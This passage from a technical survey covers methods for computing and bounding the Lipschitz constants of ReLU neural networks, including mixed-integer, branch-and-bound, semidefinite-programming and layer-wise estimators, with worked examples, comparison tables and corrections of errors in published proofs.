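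The problem is that both neurons have their kink at the same point. Jordan and Dimakis prove that the chain rule returns exactly the elements of Clarke's generalized Jacobian if a network is in general position. A network is in general position if, for any k neurons, the set of inputs at which all k pre-activations are zero is either empty or has dimension d − k. For a network with one input, this means that no two neurons have a kink at the same point. The example network, with kinks at 0, 1 and 2, satisfies this condition. The weights and biases that violate it form a set of measure zero, so a tiny random change to the biases fixes the identity example. Even without that change, LipMIP never underestimates the Lipschitz constant, because the true slopes on either side of a kink are always among the combinations it maximizes over.

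### LipBaB

*LipBaB* (2021) replaces the general solver with a specialized branch and bound search. It first computes pre-activation bounds over the region and marks each neuron as on, off or undecided. It then assigns each undecided neuron's derivative the interval from 0 to 1 and multiplies through the layers to get an interval for every entry of the Jacobian. These intervals give an upper bound on the Jacobian's norm. The search repeatedly takes the part of the region with the largest upper bound and splits it at an undecided neuron, with the neuron on in one part and off in the other. If the neuron is in the earliest undecided layer, its pre-activation is linear in the input, so the split is along a hyperplane.

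When the part with the largest upper bound has no undecided neurons left, its Jacobian is known exactly. No Jacobian in any other part can have a larger norm, so this norm is the Lipschitz constant. In the example region, the initial bounds on the slope are 0 and 2. Splitting at the second neuron leaves x ≤ 1, where the slope is 1, and x ≥ 1, where it lies between 0 and 1, so one split proves that the constant is 1. Because LipBaB only needs to evaluate or bound the norm of a matrix, it works for any l_p norm, including l2. If it runs out of time, the largest remaining upper bound is still valid for a certificate.

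### Eight estimators against the exact value

Exact constants let researchers measure the errors of faster methods. Jordan and Dimakis compared eight estimators of the local l-infinity constant on two sets of networks. The first set distinguished handwritten ones from sevens and had 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons. The estimates for these networks covered l-infinity balls of radius 0.1. The second set had ten inputs and learned artificial data, and the estimates covered the whole unit cube. The table gives average errors relative to LipMIP.

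| Method | Result | Error, digits | Time | Error, artificial data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of 1,000 sampled gradients | lower bound | −42% | 0.33 s | −33% | 0.30 s |
| CLEVER | estimate | −37% | 20.6 s | +28% | 1.8 s |
| LipMIP | exact | 0 | 69.2 s | 0 | 38.8 s |
| LipLP | upper bound | +39% | 0.23 s | +362% | 0.03 s |
| FastLip | upper bound | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% | 0.001 s |
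| LipSDP | upper bound | +114% | 20.6 s | +39% | 2.7 s |
| Greedy SeqLip | estimate | +120% | 0.02 s | +99% | 0.02 s |
| Product bound | upper bound | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% | under 0.001 s |

CLEVER extrapolates from sampled gradients. It overestimates the constant on one of the two tasks and underestimates it on the other, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound. An estimate that is 42% too low would make certified radii 72% too large. FastLip, which propagates intervals through the Jacobian, is nearly as accurate as LipLP and takes a small fraction of the time. Both are accurate on the small balls but inaccurate on the unit cube, where many more neurons are likely to be unstable.

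The table is unfair to LipSDP, which uses semidefinite programming to bound the global l2 constant, because the comparison is for a local l-infinity constant. To convert between the norms, Jordan and Dimakis multiplied LipSDP's result by √n, where n is the number of inputs. This factor is 28 for the digit images. The 114% error therefore combines the looseness of LipSDP with the error added by changing the norm and ignoring the region. On the unit cube, where the region matters less and √n is only 3.2, LipSDP gave the tightest upper bound.

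In a second comparison, for l1 perturbations of the digit images, LipSDP's reported error was 16,147%. Jordan and Dimakis say they applied the factor √n = 28 here too, but this conversion does not need it, since the largest entry of a gradient never exceeds its Euclidean length. Without the factor, the bound would be about 5.8 times the exact constant instead of 162 times.

LipMIP's running time on the digit networks had a standard deviation of 70 seconds, as large as its mean. Stopping the solver early also gives a valid upper bound, but saves little time if the bound has to be tight. In a separate test on artificial data, computing the exact answer took 60 seconds on average. Stopping at a guaranteed gap of at most 10% took 51 seconds, while stopping at a gap of at most 100% took 15 seconds and left an average error of 70%. On random networks, reaching the 10% guarantee took 356 seconds,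 compared with 363 for the exact answer.

Jordan and Dimakis also used LipMIP to track the exact constant during training, which a loose bound cannot do reliably. For a small classifier with two inputs, the constant grew during training under every method they tried. Penalizing the squared size of the weights, a common way to keep a network smooth, led to a larger constant than no penalty. Training on adversarial examples kept the constant lowest. They tested one dataset and one architecture, so other networks may behave differently.

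## LipSDP: Lipschitz bounds by semidefinite programming

The product bound is fast but loose, and exact computation is practical only for small networks. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) proposed a method in between, LipSDP, in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. Unlike the product bound, LipSDP uses the fact that the slope of a ReLU is never negative. It computes its bound by solving a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex optimization problem that constrains a matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. In 2026, Kuang and colleagues still described semidefinite programming as a leading method for verifying Lipschitz bounds.

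### A quadratic inequality for each neuron

Suppose we run a network on two inputs and compare the results. Let Δv be the change in one neuron's pre-activation and Δz the change in its output. A line through two points on the graph of ReLU has a slope between 0 and 1, so Δz = s · Δv for some s in that range, and

Δz · (Δv − Δz) = s(1 − s) · Δv² ≥ 0.

This is an incremental quadratic constraint, a quadratic inequality relating the change in an activation's input to the change in its output. It is equivalent to the slope bound, because any pair Δv, Δz that satisfies it also has a slope between 0 and 1. For an activation whose slopes lie between α and β, the same argument gives (Δz − αΔv)(βΔv − Δz) ≥ 0. Fazlyab and colleagues use the range from 0 to 1 for ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid, although this range is loose for the sigmoid.

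Expanding the inequality shows what it adds to the product bound:

2Δz · (Δv − Δz) = Δv² − Δz² − (Δv − Δz)².

The product bound uses only that Δz² is at most Δv². The last term makes the LipSDP inequality stronger, and it excludes negative slopes.

### The matrix for one hidden layer

Take a network W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ and two inputs that differ by Δx. The biases cancel, so the pre-activations change by Δv = W₁Δx and the network's output changes by W₂Δz. Each hidden neuron i satisfies its own inequality. Multiplying that inequality by 2t_i, where the multiplier t_i can be any non-negative number, and adding over all neurons gives

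Σ 2t_i · Δz_i · (Δv_i − Δz_i) ≥ 0.

To prove that √ρ is a Lipschitz bound, we have to show that ‖W₂Δz‖² is at most ρ‖Δx‖². It is enough to find multipliers for which

‖W₂Δz‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + Σ 2t_i · Δz_i · (Δv_i − Δz_i) ≤ 0

holds for all vectors Δx and Δz, including pairs that the network never produces. For the pairs it does produce, the sum is not negative, so the first two terms together cannot be positive.

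The left-hand side is a quadratic form in the entries of Δx and Δz. Its matrix M has the block rows

(−ρI, W₁ᵀT)
(TW₁, −2T + W₂ᵀW₂),

where T is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers. The inequality holds for all vectors exactly when M is negative semidefinite, meaning that it has no positive eigenvalues. LipSDP looks for the smallest ρ for which some T achieves this.

This problem is convex because the entries of M are linear in ρ and T. If two choices of ρ and T both make M negative semidefinite, so does their average, since adding two such matrices cannot create a positive eigenvalue. A solver can therefore find the global minimum. But if the weights are also variables, as in training, the block TW₁ contains products of variables and the problem is no longer convex, as ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) explain in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained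 Networks*.

Setting every multiplier to ‖W₂‖² makes M negative semidefinite at ρ = ‖W₂‖² · ‖W₁‖², which is the square of the product bound. So the best LipSDP bound is never worse than the product bound.

### LipSDP on the example network

In the example network, W₁ is the column (1, 1, 1) and W₂ is the row (1, −1, 1), so all three pre-activations change by Δx. With every multiplier equal to 2, the smallest possible ρ is 4. One can check this without computing eigenvalues, because

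4Δx² − Δf² = 4 Σ Δz_i(Δx − Δz_i) + (2Δx − Δz₁ − Δz₂ − Δz₃)² + 2(Δz₁ − Δz₃)² + 2Δz₂²,

where Δf = Δz₁ − Δz₂ + Δz₃ is the change in the output. The sum on the right is non-negative by the slope inequalities, and the other terms are squares. So |Δf| is at most 2|Δx|, and LipSDP gives the bound 2, between the product bound of 3 and the true constant of 1. The certified radius at x = 1.5 is 0.25.

The same identity shows why the bound cannot be lower. Every term on the right vanishes when Δz₁ = Δz₃ = Δx and Δz₂ = 0, which corresponds to the first and third neurons being on and the second off. The biases make this pattern impossible, but they do not appear in M. As the section on the product bound showed, no method that ignores the biases can give a valid bound below 2 for these weights.

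A LipSDP bound is at least the largest Jacobian norm possible when each neuron's gate is chosen independently between 0 and 1. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, call this number the formal global Lipschitz constant. SeqLip starts from the same number. The formal global Lipschitz constant of the example network is 2, so the entire gap between the LipSDP bound and the true Lipschitz constant comes from treating the gates as independent.

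LipSDP's bound can also exceed the formal constant because the method combines the constraints into one inequality with fixed multipliers. Kuang and colleagues call this step, the S-procedure, lossy. A Lipschitz bound may follow from the slope inequalities even when no choice of multipliers proves it.

### Several hidden layers

For a deeper network, LipSDP writes down the same inequality for every hidden neuron and adds them all. With two hidden layers, the matrix has the block rows

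(−ρI, W₁ᵀT₁, 0)
(T₁W₁, −2T₁, W₂ᵀT₂)
(0, T₂W₂, −2T₂ + W₃ᵀW₃).

Each further layer adds one row and one column of blocks, and non-zero blocks link only neighbouring layers. To write this for any depth, stack Δx and the output changes of all the hidden layers into one vector. Let A be the matrix that turns this vector into the changes in all pre-activations, and B the matrix that picks out the hidden outputs. The condition is then that

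AᵀTB + BᵀTA − 2BᵀTB + D

is negative semidefinite, where D is zero except for the block −ρI for the input and the block W_KᵀW_K for the last hidden layer. For the pairwise certificate, the difference between two rows of W_K takes the place of the whole matrix.

A convolution is also a linear map, so in principle LipSDP can treat it as a very large weight matrix. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024) avoids that matrix by treating images as infinitely large, and lists the resulting error at the image edges as one reason its bounds are not tight.

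### One multiplier per layer or per neuron

Fazlyab and colleagues describe three variants, which differ in how they restrict T. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per layer, and LipSDP-Neuron uses one per neuron. LipSDP-Network adds a multiplier for every pair of neurons, so T is no longer diagonal.

On the example network, LipSDP-Layer gives a bound of 2, because all the multipliers are equal. Suppose we replace ReLU(x) with ReLU(100x)/100, the rescaling that raised the product bound to about 141. With its single multiplier, LipSDP-Layer then gives a bound above 70, while LipSDP-Neuron still gives 2. The rescaling multiplies both Δv and Δz for the first neuron by 100, and dividing that neuron's multiplier by 10,000 compensates exactly. Rescaling a neuron therefore never changes the LipSDP-Neuron bound, but it can make the LipSDP-Layer bound arbitrarily loose.

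### The error in the coupled variant

LipSDP-Network was meant to be the tightest of the three. All hidden neurons apply the same function, so at a single input the points (v_i, z_i) and (v_j, z_j) for two neurons lie on the same graph. The line through them has a slope between 0 and 1. Fazlyab and colleagues concluded that the changes in the two neurons obey the same rule:

(Δz_i − Δz_j) · ((Δv_i − Δv_j) − (Δz_i − Δz_j)) ≥ 0.

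This does not follow, because the change in a neuron's output, ReLU(v_i + Δv_i) − ReLU(v_i), depends on the starting value v_i as well as on Δv_i. Two neurons usually start from different values, so their changes do not lie on the graph of one function.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, disproved the inequality with a pair of ReLU neurons. The pre-activations are (0, 1) at one input and (−1.5, 0) at the other, so they differ by (1.5, 1) and the outputs differ by (0, 1). The left-hand side above is −1 × (0.5 + 1) = −1.5, which is negative. The quadratic form of the SDP doubles this to −3. Pauli and colleagues print −2, which is also negative.

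They also constructed a complete network for which the coupled variant fails:

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

It resembles a cosine near zero, and its true Lipschitz constant is about 0.93. Both hidden neurons have the same input weight, so their pre-activations always change by the same amount. The coupled inequality then reduces to −(Δz₁ − Δz₂)² ≥ 0, which forces their outputs to change equally too. Since the network computes the difference between the neurons, the SDP wrongly implies that the network's output never changes, and it is feasible for every positive ρ, however small. Dividing a margin by such a bound could therefore certify an arbitrarily large radius.

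The error would be easy to miss on the example network, because coupling lowers the bound from 2 towards the correct value, 1. All three pre-activations change together there too, so coupling makes the three output changes equal. But the SDP is the same for the biases 0, −2 and −1, where the true constant is 2, so the lowered bound is too small for that network.

The theorem can be repaired by allowing only diagonal matrices T, which leaves the layer and neuron variants. Pauli et al. and ul Abdeen et al. both restate the theorem in this form. LipSDP-Network is unsound, so its results are not certificates. Its bounds came out lower than those of the other variants, but they may be below the true constant, so this is not evidence of tightness.

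### How much the relaxation can lose

For networks with one hidden layer and one output, Wang and colleagues prove a bound on how far LipSDP-Neuron can exceed the formal l2 constant. When neuron k is on, it adds the vector a_k, its input weights times its output weight, to the gradient. The formal l2 constant is the maximum length of Σ y_k a_k, where each y_k is 0 or 1. Substituting y_k = (1 + σ_k)/2 makes the squared length a quadratic function of the signs σ_k = ±1, which is then maximized over those signs.

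Searching all combinations of signs takes exponential time. The usual relaxation, which Goemans and Williamson's max-cut algorithm made famous, replaces each sign with a unit vector and each product of two signs with the inner product of their vectors. (An extra sign turns the linear terms into products.) The inner products form a matrix with ones on its diagonal and no negative eigenvalues, so finding the best vectors is an SDP.

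Wang and colleagues show that this SDP and LipSDP-Neuron are duals of each other and have the same optimal value. The little Grothendieck inequality implies that allowing vectors in place of signs raises the maximum of this type of quadratic expression by a factor of at most π/2. Taking the square root gives a LipSDP-Neuron bound that is at most √(π/2), or about 1.25, times the formal constant.

No polynomial-time method can guarantee a smaller factor unless P = NP. Briët, Regev and Saket proved this in 2017 for maximizing ‖Ax‖₂ over sign vectors x, which is a special case of computing the formal constant. This is because, if we give each neuron a copy with the opposite output weight, the two gates together multiply a_k by a number between −1 and 1, and the maximum is reached when each of these numbers is −1 or 1. The guarantee does not apply to the true constant, which the biases can make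 much smaller than the formal one.

The same approach gives direct bounds for l-infinity perturbations. This avoids converting from l2, which multiplied LipSDP's bound by 28 on digit images in Jordan and Dimakis's comparison. Wang and colleagues replace the limit on the length of Δx with a separate constraint, Δx_j² ≤ 1, for each input, each with its own multiplier. For one hidden layer, the full Grothendieck inequality guarantees that the resulting bound is less than 1.783 times the formal constant. For l_p norms with p strictly between 1 and 2, the formal constant cannot be efficiently approximated within any constant factor under standard assumptions. At p = 1 it is easy to compute again, by the entry-by-entry argument of the last section.

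### Measured tightness

Wang and colleagues tested their l-infinity method, GeoLIP, on networks trained to classify MNIST digits. The table gives bounds for the logit of the digit 8 and the largest gradient norm across 200,000 random inputs.

| Hidden layers | Product bound | GeoLIP | Largest sampled gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 16 neurons | 578.54 | 185.18 | 175.24 |
| 1 layer of 256 neurons | 2,697.38 | 425.04 | 306.98 |
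| 7 layers of 64 neurons | 82,370,000 | 8,327.2 | 1,130.6 |

For the smallest network, Wang and colleagues could also try every activation pattern, which gave a formal constant of 175.24, the same as the largest sampled gradient. The true constant lies between these two numbers, so it is also 175.24. Treating the gates as independent therefore adds no error for this network, and GeoLIP's error of 5.7% comes entirely from the relaxation. The true constants of the other two networks are unknown. For the deepest network, GeoLIP's bound is about 10,000 times smaller than the product bound, but still 7.4 times the largest sampled gradient.

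Fazlyab and colleagues tested the l2 version on MNIST classifiers with five hidden layers. LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than SeqLip and a method by Combettes and Pesquet. They also report that their bounds almost coincide with the true Lipschitz constants, but they base this on a comparison with ‖W_K · … · W₁‖, the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they wrongly treat as a lower bound on the true constant. This is the norm of the Jacobian with every neuron on, and the network may have no input where that happens. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its true constant is 1, but the norm of the product is 2.

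The norm of the product is a valid lower bound on the formal constant because switching on every gate is one of the allowed choices. The experiment therefore indicates that LipSDP-Neuron came close to the formal constant on these networks. How far the biases lower the true constant is still unknown.

### Valid constraints on pairs of neurons

Correct constraints that link neurons do exist. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, prove that the changes in any two ReLUs satisfy

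(Δv₁ − Δv₂)² + 2Δz₁Δz₂ ≥ 0.

If Δv₁ and Δv₂ have the same sign, so do the output changes Δz₁ and Δz₂, and both terms are non-negative. If the signs differ, the product Δz₁Δz₂ may be negative, but it is never below Δv₁Δv₂, because neither output changes by more than its input. In that case the left-hand side is at least Δv₁² + Δv₂².

They also describe every incremental quadratic constraint that a layer of n ReLUs satisfies. Each neuron can be on or off at each of the two inputs, which makes 4ⁿ cases. Within one case, the signs of all the pre-activations are fixed, and only their absolute values can vary. A constraint is valid if, in every case, the matrix of its quadratic form in these absolute values is copositive, which means that the form is non-negative whenever its variables are. Copositivity is a weaker requirement than having no negative eigenvalues. For example, the matrix with rows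 (0, 1) and (1, 0) has the eigenvalue −1, but it is copositive because its quadratic form is 2xy.

Testing whether a matrix is copositive is hard (co-NP-complete), so Vahedi Noori and colleagues require each matrix to be the sum of a matrix with no negative eigenvalues and a matrix with no negative entries. Every such sum is copositive, so the bounds are valid. With up to four rows, every copositive matrix is such a sum, but for larger matrices the requirement may exclude some valid constraints. The method can handle only a few neurons because it has 4ⁿ cases.

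The test network has three inputs, hidden layers of two neurons and one neuron, and two outputs. LipSDP with diagonal multipliers gave a bound of 1.2528, and adding the new pair constraint did not change it. The complete set gave 1.1817, which matched the largest ratio of output change to input change among ten million random pairs of inputs. Checking the on/off combinations of the neurons by hand confirms this value, since the Jacobian has norm 1.1817 with all three neurons on and no other combination gives a larger norm. LipSDP's 6% excess on this network therefore came from the relaxation, and better multipliers removed it.

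No incremental constraint can give a bound below 2 on the example network. With suitable starting values, three ReLUs can produce the changes Δv = (1, 1, 1) and Δz = (1, 0, 1), so every valid constraint must allow them, and they give a slope of 2.

Some activations need constraints of their own because they do not act on each number separately. MaxMin, for example, replaces two numbers a and b with the larger and the smaller of them. It can be written with a ReLU, as b + ReLU(a − b) and a − ReLU(a − b), so LipSDP can be applied to it. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) instead derives tighter constraints from properties of sorting, including that it preserves the sum of its inputs. It also covers GroupSort, which sorts larger groups, and the Householder activation, which either leaves a vector unchanged or reflects it.

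### Copositive multipliers that use the biases

Lowering the bound below the formal constant requires information about the biases. They cancel when a constraint compares two arbitrary inputs, but not when it describes the neurons' values at one input. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, use constraints of this kind for networks with one hidden layer. A ReLU with pre-activation v and output z always satisfies

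z ≥ 0, z − v ≥ 0 and z · (z − v) = 0.

Ebihara and colleagues put the number 1, all the differences z − v and all the outputs z into one vector. None of its entries is negative, so every copositive matrix gives a valid quadratic inequality. The products z · (z − v) are zero, so they can be added with multipliers of either sign. The inequalities depend on the biases because v = W₁x + b₁. The coupled constraint that failed for changes is valid here because it compares two neurons at the same input. The copositive set includes this constraint. *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers* (2022) had used such multipliers to study whether recurrent networks are stable.

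A short calculation shows how such constraints tighten the bound on the example network. For x > 0, the first neuron is on. Let a = ReLU(x − 2) be the third neuron's output and b = ReLU(1 − x) the amount by which the second neuron's output exceeds its pre-activation. Then f(x) = 1 + a − b. The zero products give a² = (x − 2)a and b² = (1 − x)b, and therefore

(x − 1.5)(a − b) = a² + b² + (a + b)/2 ≥ (a − b)².

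The last step requires only that a, b and ab are non-negative. Since a − b is the change in the output from f(1.5) = 1, the output changes by at most |x − 1.5|. This lowers the factor from 2 to 1, which raises the certified radius at x = 1.5 from 0.25 to 0.5, the largest the exact global constant allows.

Ebihara and colleagues use only copositive matrices with no negative entries in their SDP, which keeps the problem tractable. The SDP bounds the largest distance between the output at a given input and the output at any other point within l2 distance ε. They call this distance the local Lipschitz constant, although it is not divided by the size of the perturbation and one of the two inputs is fixed. It is enough for a certificate, because the prediction cannot change within ε if the distance is less than the margin divided by √2.

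The solution to the dual of this SDP is a matrix H whose rank can show that the bound is exact. If H has rank one, it is the product of a vector and its transpose, and the vector consists of the number 1, an input and a list of neuron outputs. The dual's constraints ensure that the network computes those outputs at that input. The input lies within distance ε of the original input and changes the output by the full amount of the bound, so the bound is exact and the input is a worst case. If H has a higher rank, the bound may or may not be exact. In the example network, the SDP bound for inputs within 1 of x = 1.5 is 1 (treating the first neuron as linear), while the true largest change is 0.5, so no optimal H has rank one.

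Ebihara and colleagues applied the test to an MNIST classifier with 500 hidden neurons. The full SDP was too large to solve, but 474 of the neurons were stable for perturbations of l2 size up to 0.1 around one image of a 2. Replacing the always-on neurons with a linear map and deleting the always-off ones leaves an equivalent network with 26 ReLUs. The SDP for this network gave a bound of 0.1416, and H had rank one up to numerical precision. The bound is below the margin divided by √2, which was 0.1485, so the prediction is certified at radius 0.1.

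## Making semidefinite and polynomial estimators scale

LipSDP's matrix has a row for every input and every hidden neuron, and a standard solver has to factor matrices of that size many times. Later methods handle larger networks by breaking up the matrix, choosing the multipliers by formula, or replacing the solver. Most of them give a looser bound as a result.

### Running times and splitting

Fazlyab and colleagues timed LipSDP-Neuron on networks with one hidden layer, using a 9-core processor with 16 GB of memory. It took 5 seconds for 500 neurons, 82 seconds for 1,500 and 735 seconds for 3,000. Doubling the width from 1,500 to 3,000 multiplied the time by about nine. LipSDP-Layer has one multiplier per layer, but it took 473 seconds for 3,000 neurons because its matrix is just as large.

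For a deep network, they split the layers into groups, bound each group with LipSDP and multiply the bounds. With groups of five layers, this took 708 seconds to bound a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Each group can be bounded independently, so several computers can share the work. But multiplying across a cut has the same weakness as the product bound. Cutting the example network between its two weight matrices gives the product bound of 3, instead of LipSDP's 2. Cutting between layers also doesn't help when a single layer is too wide.

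### Chordal sparsity

In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) break up the matrix without loosening the bound. They use the fact that its non-zero blocks link only neighbouring layers. A small matrix with the same pattern has the rows

(1, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1), (0, 1, 1).

To show that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues, we can split the 2 in the middle into 1 + 1. The matrix is then the sum of two overlapping 2-by-2 blocks, each with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), and neither block has a negative eigenvalue.

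Such a split always exists if the pattern of non-zero entries is chordal. The pattern defines a graph with a point for each row and a line between two points if the corresponding entry may be non-zero. It is chordal if every cycle of four or more points has a line between two points that are not neighbours on the cycle. LipSDP's matrix has this property, and each of its blocks covers two neighbouring layers. For a network with two inputs and 49 hidden layers of 50 neurons, the solver handles blocks of at most 100 rows instead of one matrix with 2,452 rows, and the optimal bound is the same.

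The solver must also find how to divide the entries that two blocks share, which adds variables and equations. Xue and colleagues found their method much faster than LipSDP beyond about 20 layers, but not necessarily faster at 10 or fewer. They reported that coupling nearby neurons tightened the bound by at least an order of magnitude. Those tighter values rely on the false inequality behind LipSDP-Network, so they are not certificates, as noted in a footnote added after publication.

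### ECLipsE: one layer at a time

Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, go through the network layer by layer and carry a single matrix forward. Let W₁ to W_K be the weight matrices and T_k the diagonal matrix of multipliers for hidden layer k. Starting from M₀ = I, compute

M_k = 2T_k − T_k W_k M_{k−1}⁻¹ W_kᵀ T_k

for each hidden layer. If every M_k has only positive eigenvalues, then

L² = ‖W_K M_{K−1}⁻¹ W_Kᵀ‖

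gives a Lipschitz bound L.

The matrix M_k records how far layer k's output Δz can move when the input moves by Δx, through the inequality ΔzᵀM_kΔz ≤ ‖Δx‖². This describes an ellipsoid that contains every possible Δz. To get from one layer to the next, let u be the change that enters layer k, so that uᵀM_{k−1}u ≤ ‖Δx‖². The slope inequalities make 2ΔzᵀT_k(W_k u − Δz) non-negative, so subtracting it preserves the inequality:

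uᵀM_{k−1}u − 2ΔzᵀT_k(W_k u − Δz) ≤ ‖Δx‖².

For a given Δz, the left-hand side is smallest at u = M_{k−1}⁻¹W_kᵀT_kΔz, where it equals ΔzᵀM_kΔz.

Xu and Sivaranjani prove that these conditions together are equivalent to LipSDP's matrix inequality, so the best multipliers would give LipSDP's bound. The method can lose tightness only because it fixes each T_k before processing the rest of the network. ECLipsE uses the next layer's weights to choose the T_k that minimizes ‖W_{k+1} M_k⁻¹ W_{k+1}ᵀ‖. Each choice requires solving an SDP no larger than a single layer.

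ECLipsE-Fast does not look ahead and solves no SDP. It computes F_k = W_k M_{k−1}⁻¹ W_kᵀ and its norm s_k, and sets

T_k = I/s_k, so that M_k = (2/s_k) I − F_k/s_k².

All eigenvalues of M_k are at least 1/s_k. Replacing M_k by I/s_k at every layer would give the product bound, so ECLipsE-Fast is never worse than that. (The published proof writes M_k = I/s_k as an equation, which would make the two bounds equal. It should be an inequality.)

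In the example network, F₁ is the 3-by-3 matrix of ones and s₁ = 3. M₁ therefore has the eigenvalue 1/3 along (1, 1, 1) and 2/3 in the directions orthogonal to it, which gives L² = 5. ECLipsE-Fast's bound is √5, or about 2.24, and it certifies a radius of 0.224 at x = 1.5. ECLipsE gives a bound of 2, the same as LipSDP, because there are no later layers that it would fail to take into account.

For n hidden layers of m neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani give the computational complexity of LipSDP as order n⁴m⁴, that of ECLipsE as nm⁴ and that of ECLipsE-Fast as nm³. Both ECLipsE methods therefore scale linearly with depth, but ECLipsE is still slow on wide networks. With 50 layers, it exceeded a 30-minute limit once the width reached 300.

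### Tighter formulas

ECLipsE-Fast's choice of T_k is only one of many that work. Any diagonal T_k with positive entries is valid if T_k⁻¹ − F_k/2 has only positive eigenvalues. Syed and Hu use this condition to derive several other formulas. The simplest, ECLipsE-SN, multiplies ECLipsE-Fast's T_k by a constant c between 0 and 2. On the example network this gives

L² = 4/c + 1/(c(2 − c)),

which is 5 at c = 1 and reaches its minimum of 4 at c = 1.5. A better constant thus recovers LipSDP's bound of 2 without an SDP.

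ECLipsE-GC gives each neuron its own multiplier, c divided by the sum of the absolute values in that neuron's row of F_k. It relies on Gershgorin's theorem, which implies that a symmetric matrix has only positive eigenvalues if each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Row sums are also faster to compute than a norm. ECLipsE-Shift sets aside the diagonal of F_k/2, bounds the norm of what remains and adds the diagonal back. Every formula gives a valid bound, so one can compute them all and keep the smallest.

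Syed and Hu generated their random test networks with Xu and Sivaranjani's code, and the ECLipsE-Fast results agree to every printed digit, so we can put the two sets of results side by side. These are for networks with 100 neurons per layer:

| Layers | Product bound | ECLipsE-Fast | ECLipsE-GC | ECLipsE | LipSDP-Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.346 | 0.310 | 0.30 | 0.276 | 0.276 |
| 30 | 2.52 | 2.20 | 2.11 | 1.90 | no result |
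| 50 | 46.5 | 39.5 | 37.4 | 33.3 | no result |
| 100 | 95.3 | 74.6 | 67.6 | 57.7 | no result |

At 20 layers, LipSDP-Neuron took 789 seconds on a laptop, ECLipsE 36 seconds and ECLipsE-Fast 0.07 seconds. At 100 layers, ECLipsE took 189 seconds and ECLipsE-Fast 0.19 seconds.

Fixing the multipliers one layer at a time loosens the bound very little. Wherever both methods finished, ECLipsE's bound was within about 1% of LipSDP-Neuron's, and ECLipsE-Fast's was within 1% of LipSDP-Layer's. Nearly all of ECLipsE-Fast's extra looseness must therefore come from using one multiplier per layer, as LipSDP-Layer does. This also explains how ECLipsE-GC, which uses a separate multiplier for each neuron, could give a tighter bound than LipSDP-Layer at 30 layers (2.11 versus 2.20).

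No formula is best in every case. On four MNIST classifiers, ECLipsE-Shift gave the tightest bounds, 3% to 8% below those from ECLipsE-Fast, while ECLipsE-GC gave looser bounds than ECLipsE-Fast on three of the four.

Xu and Sivaranjani also tested CPLip, Combettes and Pesquet's method, and its values were 36% to 46% lower than LipSDP-Neuron's. This conflicts with Fazlyab and colleagues' experiments, in which LipSDP-Neuron was tighter. Either way, CPLip's running time grows exponentially with depth. It took 615 seconds for 20 layers of 40 neurons and did not finish within 15 minutes for 20 layers of 60.

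### Replacing the solver

Another approach keeps LipSDP's full optimization problem but solves it with gradient steps, as in network training. *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces LipDiff, which does this by replacing the constraint that a matrix has no positive eigenvalues with a penalty on its largest eigenvalue.

A version for one hidden layer shows why this gives valid bounds. Take any ρ and any non-negative multipliers, and let μ be the largest eigenvalue of LipSDP's matrix, or zero if that is negative. For an input change of length 1, the norm of the first layer limits the combined squared length of Δx and Δz to some number R. The quadratic form in LipSDP is then at most Rμ instead of at most zero, so

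L² = ρ + Rμ

gives a Lipschitz bound. One can minimize this expression without constraints, and for large enough R the minimum equals LipSDP's optimum. Finding the largest eigenvalue takes only matrix-vector products, which need far less memory than a standard SDP solver.

In the example network, R = 4 is enough. With ρ and all multipliers at zero, μ is 3 and the bound is √12, or about 3.46, which is worse than the product bound. With ρ = 4 and all multipliers at 2, μ is zero and the bound is 2. A run that stops early still gives a valid bound as long as the program does not underestimate μ, but it may be very loose.

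This may be what happened when Xu and Sivaranjani ran LipDiff on their random networks, using two A100 graphics processors with 80 GB each. Its bound was 1.7 times the product bound for 20 layers of 80 neurons and 2.6 million times the product bound for 50 layers of 40. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, and other settings might have given tighter bounds. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) calls the eigenvalue version EP-LipSDP and describes it as tighter than ECLipsE-Fast and its variants but needing more time and memory.

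### Polynomial optimization

LiPopt, by Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, works with the gradient instead of pairs of inputs. By the chain rule, each entry of the gradient is a sum over paths through the network, and each path contributes the product of its weights and gates, so the gradient is a polynomial in the gates. For l-infinity perturbations, LiPopt bounds the l1 norm of the gradient, which is the largest value of Σ t_j · ∂f/∂x_j over all t_j between −1 and 1. This sum is a polynomial in the t_j and the gates, and any upper bound on it over all such t_j and all gates between 0 and 1 is a Lipschitz bound.

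To prove that a polynomial p never exceeds λ, it is enough to write λ − p as a sum of products that cannot be negative. The slope of the example network is s₁ − s₂ + s₃, where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the gates, and

2 − (s₁ − s₂ + s₃) = (1 − s₁) + s₂ + (1 − s₃).

Every term on the right is non-negative, so the slope is at most 2. (It is also at least −1, so 2 bounds its absolute value.) A deeper network needs products of several factors. If two neurons follow one another with weights of 1, the slope is s₁s₂, and the proof that it is at most 1 is

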